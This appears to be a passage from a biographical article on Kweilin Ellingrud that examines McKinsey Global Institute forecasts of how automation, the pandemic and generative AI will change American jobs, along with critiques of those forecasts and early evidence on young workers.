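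The running total of claims passed 57 million in late August, but its closeness to McKinsey's estimate was a coincidence. The total counts every new claim, including those from people who went back to work and lost their jobs again. By August, employers had restored almost half of the lost jobs. Nearly four in five of the people unemployed in April had described their layoffs as temporary, and many of those layoffs were. Total employment returned to its February 2020 level in the middle of 2022.

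### The future of work after COVID-19

In February 2021, MGI published *The future of work after COVID-19*, with Lund as lead author and Ellingrud listed fifth of seven. It again looked ahead to 2030 and used the full automation method, but added the changes in behavior that its authors expected to outlast the virus. It covered eight countries: China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

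The new element was physical proximity. The study scored each of the 800 occupations on how close people work to others, how often they deal with them, and whether the work has to happen indoors and at a particular site. It then sorted the occupations into ten "arenas". Medical care and personal care, such as hairdressing, scored high. Outdoor work such as farming and construction scored low, as did office work at a computer, because people can do much of it at home.

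The authors argued that jobs done close to other people would change most, even after vaccines removed the danger, because the pandemic had sped up three trends. Office workers had learned to work and meet remotely, shoppers had moved online, and companies were installing more automation to cope with distancing and surges in demand. If a bank lets its staff work from home three days a week, for example, the sandwich shop downstairs gets fewer customers. Remote office work could therefore reduce jobs in food service, which can't be done remotely.

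The report estimated that 107 million workers in the eight countries, about one in 16, might need to change occupation by 2030. This was 12 percent more than MGI would have expected without the pandemic, and up to 25 percent more in the advanced economies. The 12 percent increase implies that the pandemic added about 11 million transitions to the roughly 96 million already expected.

Before the pandemic, the authors had expected most job losses to be in middle-wage factory and office work, while low-wage service jobs kept growing. They now expected low-wage jobs to decline as well. They projected that by 2030 the United States would have 4.3 million fewer jobs in customer service and food service, but nearly 800,000 more jobs in transportation.

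Their expectations for remote work have been the most accurate. They thought that 20 to 25 percent of workers in advanced economies could work from home at least three days a week, and Americans have done roughly a quarter of their paid workdays at home since 2022. Transportation and warehousing companies had added most of the projected jobs by 2022. Online shopping's share of American retail sales jumped in 2020, then fell and took several years to regain its peak.

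Low-wage service work did not follow the forecast. Restaurants and hotels struggled to find staff in 2021 and 2022, and pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid Americans. By 2023, restaurants employed about as many people as before the pandemic. The 2030 projection could still come true, especially for customer service, where AI can now do much of the work. But the immediate problem was a shortage of workers, and the projection's method estimates only how many workers employers need, not how many people will take the jobs.

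## Research on AI and American jobs as a director

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Ellingrud and her colleagues updated MGI's automation estimates to account for software that could write, summarize and program. She is the first-named author of the resulting report, published in July 2023, and the second-named author of *Workforce in motion*, which covers the same subject three years later with a longer forecast period and much more detail on how people move between jobs.

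### The 2023 report on generative AI

McKinsey Global Institute's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* projected that automation would take over tasks worth 29.5 percent of American work hours by 2030, up from the 21.5 percent its team had expected before generative AI. It estimated that 11.8 million workers might have to leave shrinking occupations between 2022 and 2030. More than four-fifths of these moves would come from office support, customer service and sales, food service, and production.

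Generative AI was not the main cause of the 12 million. It added most to the automation of work done by engineers, teachers and lawyers, occupations the authors expected to keep growing. Saurabh Sanghvi, a McKinsey partner who discussed the report with Ellingrud on the McKinsey podcast episode *Generative AI*, said that older technologies such as robots and fast-food kiosks had more influence on the findings.

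Women were 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation, because they hold so many of the office and customer service jobs. Workers earning between $30,800 and $38,200 a year were up to 14 times as likely to need one as the highest earners, while those earning even less were 10 times as likely. Confino (2023) noted in *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* that a very low wage can cost an employer less than a machine would, which may partly explain the smaller figure for the lowest-paid workers.

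The report projected that the move to clean energy, helped by federal money, would add a net total of about 700,000 jobs. That source of growth has weakened since Congress cut back many of the clean energy tax credits in 2025.

### What Ellingrud has said about AI

On the podcast, Ellingrud said she had expected automation to affect people more equally and found the 14-fold difference "really quite stunning". She wanted companies to retrain thousands of workers instead of hundreds, and to hire for skills instead of credentials. She took comfort from the prospect of more jobs at higher wages, saying that "we will have more jobs in the future than we do today".

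The report did not go that far. It described how the mix of jobs might change but did not predict total employment, and it could not rule out job losses in the short term. Ellingrud was more careful in *Will generative A.I. be good for U.S. workers?* (Chui, Ellingrud and Padhi, 2023), a Fortune article that calls the optimistic scenario "plausible—but far from guaranteed".

In 2024 she overstated the report's findings in the other direction, telling a McKinsey media event that jobs in the four shrinking categories would "be going away" (Thier, 2024, *AI isn't yet capable of snapping up jobs*). Her report had projected that by 2030 jobs would fall 18 percent in office support, 13 percent in customer service and only 2 percent in food service. At the same event she gave her main economic argument for AI, which is that output depends on the number of workers and how much each produces, and an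 aging country can't easily add workers.

Ellingrud does not appear to have stated a view on risks from AI beyond jobs, such as misuse or a loss of human control. Her interviews and articles cover work, pay, training and productivity. The 2023 report mentions "other risks associated with generative AI" in half a sentence, without naming them.

### Workforce in motion

In November 2025, MGI estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of American work hours. This is the institute's most often quoted figure on AI and jobs. Ellingrud was a director by then, but she is not one of the report's authors. Lichtenberg (2025) explained in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job* that the figure measures what technology could do, not how many jobs will disappear.

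Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimated what employers will actually do by 2035. In their base case, automation would reduce labor demand by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere would add about 41 million. That would leave the country with around five million more jobs than it has now, and fewer people to fill them because the population is aging. About 11 million workers, or 7 percent of the total, would have to change occupation. The researchers summarized their findings as "The next decade’s challenge is mobility, not scarcity" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*).

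These figures start from a forecast that automation will take over more than half of all work hours by 2035, as Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune. Most of those hours do not turn into lost jobs. A lawyer whose software drafts contracts, for example, may spend more time with clients, and her firm still needs her. According to a follow-up report from McKinsey's Institute for Economic Mobility, described in Gioino (2026), *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, employers stop needing a person for 36 to 41 percent of the automated hours, depending on the racial group. That amounts to 21 percent of all current work hours, equivalent to about 36 million of the country's roughly 170 million jobs.

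The 36 million falls to 11 million because MGI, as in its earlier studies, counts only net losses in occupations that shrink overall. Those occupations are mostly in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics, and more than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale. Low-wage workers are 7.6 times as likely as high-wage workers to have to change occupation. The growth is mainly in healthcare, construction and management. About 76 percent of the growing jobs can't be done remotely, so workers who live far from them may have to move as well as change occupation.

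Even people who stay in their current jobs would see their work change. Ramírez and her co-authors expect over 70 percent of workers to spend more than 15 percent of their working time on new tasks.

### Why 12 million and 11 million are not comparable

Gioino described the new estimate of 11 million moves as close to the 2023 estimate of 12 million, but the two cover different periods. The 2023 estimate covers eight years from 2022, or roughly 1.5 million moves a year. The new one covers ten years from 2025, or roughly 1.1 million a year.

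The new model has automation taking over more than half of work hours instead of 30 percent, and it includes different sources of growth, such as the AI building boom. The difference between the two totals therefore does not show that MGI now expects a gentler transition. The totals can't be added together either, because some of the moves projected in 2023 have presumably happened already and the two periods overlap between 2025 and 2030.

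According to the 2026 paper, about 770,000 people a year would have to move into a different occupational group, such as from retail to healthcare, which is 3.6 times the historical rate. The rest of the 11 million would change occupation within one of the 22 groups. During the pandemic, about 788,000 people a year moved between groups, which did no lasting damage, according to the paper.

That is only mildly reassuring. Workers changed fields during the pandemic recovery partly because employers were desperate for them. Ellingrud pointed out in 2023 that there were two openings for every unemployed person. A cashier who quits for a better offer from a warehouse is in a much stronger position than one whose store has closed its tills. The new projection would also need workers to keep changing fields at the pandemic rate for ten years.

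### How the report grades a pathway

The main addition in *Workforce in motion* is a way of judging whether a displaced worker could realistically get one of the new jobs. A pathway is a possible move between two occupations, and the authors grade it on four conditions:

- whether demand for the new occupation is growing
- how many of the skills it requires the worker already has
- whether the worker's pay would hold up
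- how long it takes to get any credential that the law requires

A direct pathway leads to a growing job with little retraining and no loss of pay. A winding one requires more new skills or a pay cut, and an unpaved one involves large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials. According to Neely (2026), a direct pathway takes under six months of training and a winding one takes up to two years. *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, the commentary in which Neely gives these figures, relies on a newsletter's summary of the report.

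According to Neely, 14 percent of the 11 million (about 1.5 million people) have a direct pathway, 41 percent (about 4.5 million) have a winding one and 45 percent (about 5 million) have an unpaved one. The lowest-paid workers, who are the most likely to lose their occupations, are also the least likely to have a direct pathway. About 10 percent of affected workers earning less than $38,000 have one, compared with almost 40 percent of those in the top wage bracket.

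### From administrative assistant to project manager

Tanguy Catlin, one of Ellingrud's co-authors, and Eric Kutcher, McKinsey's North America chair, described three such moves in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (2026). All three lead to occupations that are expected to grow, according to the report.

| Move | Skills that carry over | Pay | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
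| Administrative assistant to project manager | About 58% | Substantial gain | Many employers want a degree and a professional certification |
| Packager to production fabrication | About 52% | Meaningful raise | None |
| Dishwasher to home health aide | About 20% | Little room to rise | A month of instruction; many employers want more |

The administrative assistant does well on the first three conditions. Demand for project managers is growing, and the pay is much better. She already plans, schedules, documents decisions and deals with the people involved, and these tasks make up about 58 percent of a project manager's work. She would still have to learn skills such as forecasting, quality management and business development.

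She also does well on the fourth condition, at least formally, because no law requires project managers to have a license. But many job postings ask for a bachelor's degree and a certification. If she lacks the degree, getting one could take years and cost thousands of dollars, so a move that looks good on all four conditions may be closed to her in practice. The paper treats employers' preferences as "barriers", which can make a pathway worse or block it. This is sensible, but a worker then needs to know about the barriers as well as the grade.

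Catlin and Kutcher write that the question is whether assistants are "willing" to invest the time and money, but many won't be able to. They acknowledge this later in the article, noting that a parent with modest savings can reasonably turn down training that means months without pay.

A deeper difficulty with the example is that if software can do an assistant's scheduling and record-keeping, it can presumably do a project manager's too. The report projects that automation will take on about 80 percent of the hours in office and administrative support, and the more the two jobs have in common, the more of the project manager's job is exposed. According to the report, however, management depends on judgment and accountability, where AI is more likely to help people than to replace them. That may be right, but then project managers will stay employed mostly because of skills the assistant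 has yet to learn.

The United States has more than three million secretaries and administrative assistants but only about one million project management specialists, so the pathway could work for some assistants but not for most.

### Credentials

Roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. The law requires it for 38 percent of growing jobs, as with a nurse's license, and for another 47 percent it is only the employer's preference. Catlin and Kutcher call the second group "nearly half" of the credential problem, but it is 55 percent (47 of 85).

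The distinction shows who could remove each obstacle. A state legislature would have to change a licensing law, while a company could drop a degree requirement immediately. The authors recommend that employers test applicants' skills directly and create apprenticeships for their own staff, and that states cut back their licensing rules.

Employers have heard this advice for years, including from Ellingrud in 2023, and many have announced that they no longer require degrees. But Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) found in *Skills-Based Hiring* that such changes had affected fewer than one in 700 hires. Recruiters can use degrees to cut down a pile of applications quickly and defensibly, even when a degree has little to do with the job. Employers will probably keep using degrees this way until something else is as easy to use.

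### How far to trust the projection

A footnote to the report describes its numbers as model outputs, "not measurements of observed change". The range of six to 16 million transitions reflects different speeds of automation adoption and effects on labor demand. The headlines mostly gave a single figure, 11 million.

The forecast that there will be more jobs in 2035 than today is less secure than it may appear from the gap between 36 and 41 million. In the base case, employers stop needing people for about 38 percent of the hours that automation takes over. If that share were 44 percent and nothing else changed, the losses would reach 41 million and cancel the gain. Nobody in 2026 has a good way of knowing which share will be closer to the truth in 2035. More automation might also make people richer and so create more jobs, which would help offset the losses.

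Part of the growth is in jobs that do not exist yet. The authors expect AI to create work "that we cannot yet imagine", as earlier technologies did. On the 2023 podcast, Ellingrud said that 9 or 10 percent of jobs in each decade are in new occupations. Applied to today's labor market, that rate gives at least 15 million jobs, three times the projected net gain. The historical pattern is real, but earlier technologies could not do most of the new tasks they created, and AI might be able to do most of the ones it creates.

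MGI's forecasts for some occupations have also changed quickly. In its 2023 report, MGI projected that transportation jobs would grow 9 percent by 2030, but in 2026 it listed transportation and logistics among the main areas of decline. The categories may not match exactly, but a truck driver who relied on the 2023 report could reasonably feel misled.

Some economists think MGI expects adoption to happen much too fast. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) disputed several optimistic forecasts, including MGI's. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and would be profitable to use in about a quarter of those, so it would change less than 5 percent of tasks within ten years. His estimate leaves out most older kinds of automation, which MGI includes, and he based it on what AI could do in 2023. It now looks too low. His more lasting point is that a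 task can be technically easy to automate and still not be worth automating, and a small change in costs can greatly change a forecast.

Neely objects for a different reason, arguing that a net figure reassures company boards because job gains offset losses, while workers still live through the months between losing one job and qualifying for another. Ellingrud and her co-authors do not seem to have replied publicly to either critic, but they would probably agree with Neely, since they write that counting jobs is not enough.

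McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the subject. It advises companies on adopting AI and, according to Fortune (2026), uses about 20,000 AI agents itself, alongside 40,000 employees. It is very convenient for such a firm to forecast that AI will change nearly every job, that employment will grow anyway, and that companies must redesign work and retrain staff. That is a good reason to let outsiders vary the forecast's assumptions.

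### Evidence from young workers

The best early evidence on AI and employment is about people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap is relative, so if employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10 percent, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11 percent.

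Research from other countries is less clear. Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of that decline. In the United States, SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) also says AI's role in the loss of entry-level jobs is debated.

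So far, the evidence is compatible with MGI's view that AI will rearrange employment without destroying it. But it also points to a group that MGI's figure of 11 million leaves out. MGI counts workers who have to leave a shrinking occupation, and grades their pathways by the skills they bring from it. A graduate who can't get hired as a junior programmer has no occupation to leave, and so isn't counted. Employers may prefer to adjust by not hiring, since that is cheaper and draws less attention than laying people off. If they do, fewer experienced workers could have to move than MGI projects, while newcomers bear more of the burden.

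That cost could last. A 22-year-old who misses out on a first job is also late to start building what Ellingrud calls experience capital.
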